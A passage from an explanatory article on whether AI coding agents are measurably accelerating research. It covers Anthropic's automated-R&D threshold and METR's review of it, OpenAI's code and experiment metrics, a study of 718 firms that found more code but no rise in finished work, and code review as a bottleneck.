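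The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

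### OpenAI's code, experiments and capability index

OpenAI's November report tracks three kinds of research output: lines of code changed, experiments, and the company's own version of the capabilities index. These are closer measures of research progress than running time, but all three need careful interpretation.

Counting lines of code has the same problems as Anthropic's eightfold figure. In its September report, OpenAI described the amount of code as easy to collect but hard to interpret.

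The number of experiments is more informative, because a lab can't improve a model without testing changes. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August as use of Codex grew, but the company's computing capacity had also grown. If each person went from running ten experiments a month to sixteen while the chips available per person grew by 60%, the extra chips could explain the entire increase. Agents could also have caused some of it, for example by restarting crashed runs at night when the chips would otherwise be idle. The count doesn't separate these causes, and a ten-minute check of a small model counts the same as a week-long test of a large one.

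The capabilities index is the closest of the three to research acceleration, because it measures how good the models are. But both larger training runs and better methods raise it. To isolate the effect of agents, OpenAI would have to show that its scores were rising faster than before and that faster growth in computing wasn't the reason, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. OpenAI's scores already started rising faster once, with reasoning models in 2024. If agents have a large effect of their own, growth should speed up again as heavy use spreads.

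OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and says that many of its staff have the same impression. But it doesn't expect the overall pace of research to increase as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

### What happened at 718 ordinary firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has better data on ordinary firms than anyone has published on the labs. It uses about 300 million records of software work from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They cover code, meetings and the systems where firms list their tasks, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

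Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted it. This works only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI. They argue that this is plausible because the time firms need for legal approval, security checks and trials varies for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing.

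| Measure | After AI assistants | After coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Saved changes (commits) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Code submitted for review (pull requests) | 5% more | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | no clear change | no clear change |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but only the rise in commits was significant for assistants. The estimates for finished work after agents arrived were slightly positive but could easily be due to chance, and they rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks didn't appear to have become larger either, judging by predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

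Code review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

Amdahl's law suggests that the gain would have been modest even without this problem. If coding is half the work and agents make it 1.3 times as fast, output rises by about 13%. If review is another fifth of the work and takes 30% longer for each task, the gain falls to about 6%, which would be hard to detect. These shares are invented, but they show how a large increase in code can have little effect on how much a firm delivers.

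The 30% is an average over whole firms, including engineers who never used an agent, and the data end before the summer 2026 models came out. Firms that now use agents heavily may be doing better.

### Do labs escape the review bottleneck?

Human review is a bottleneck at labs too, as delays at Anthropic and Google show. The pressure on reviewers should be greater at a lab, because its code has grown so much more. If an Anthropic engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care per line would now take her whole eight-hour day. Since Anthropic's engineers still do other things, they must be leaving much of the review to AI, reading less carefully, or merging code that needs less checking.

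Labs have some advantages in reviewing code. A script for a single experiment may need only enough checking to make its result believable, whereas an insurer's payment code has to work for years. Labs can also build automatic reviewers around their own code. METR's estimate suggests that review at Anthropic hasn't cancelled out the gains from AI. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the details are redacted.

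Review is also only one of the things that can delay a research project. Even if AI checked every line of code, researchers would still need chips to test whether an idea works, and OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.
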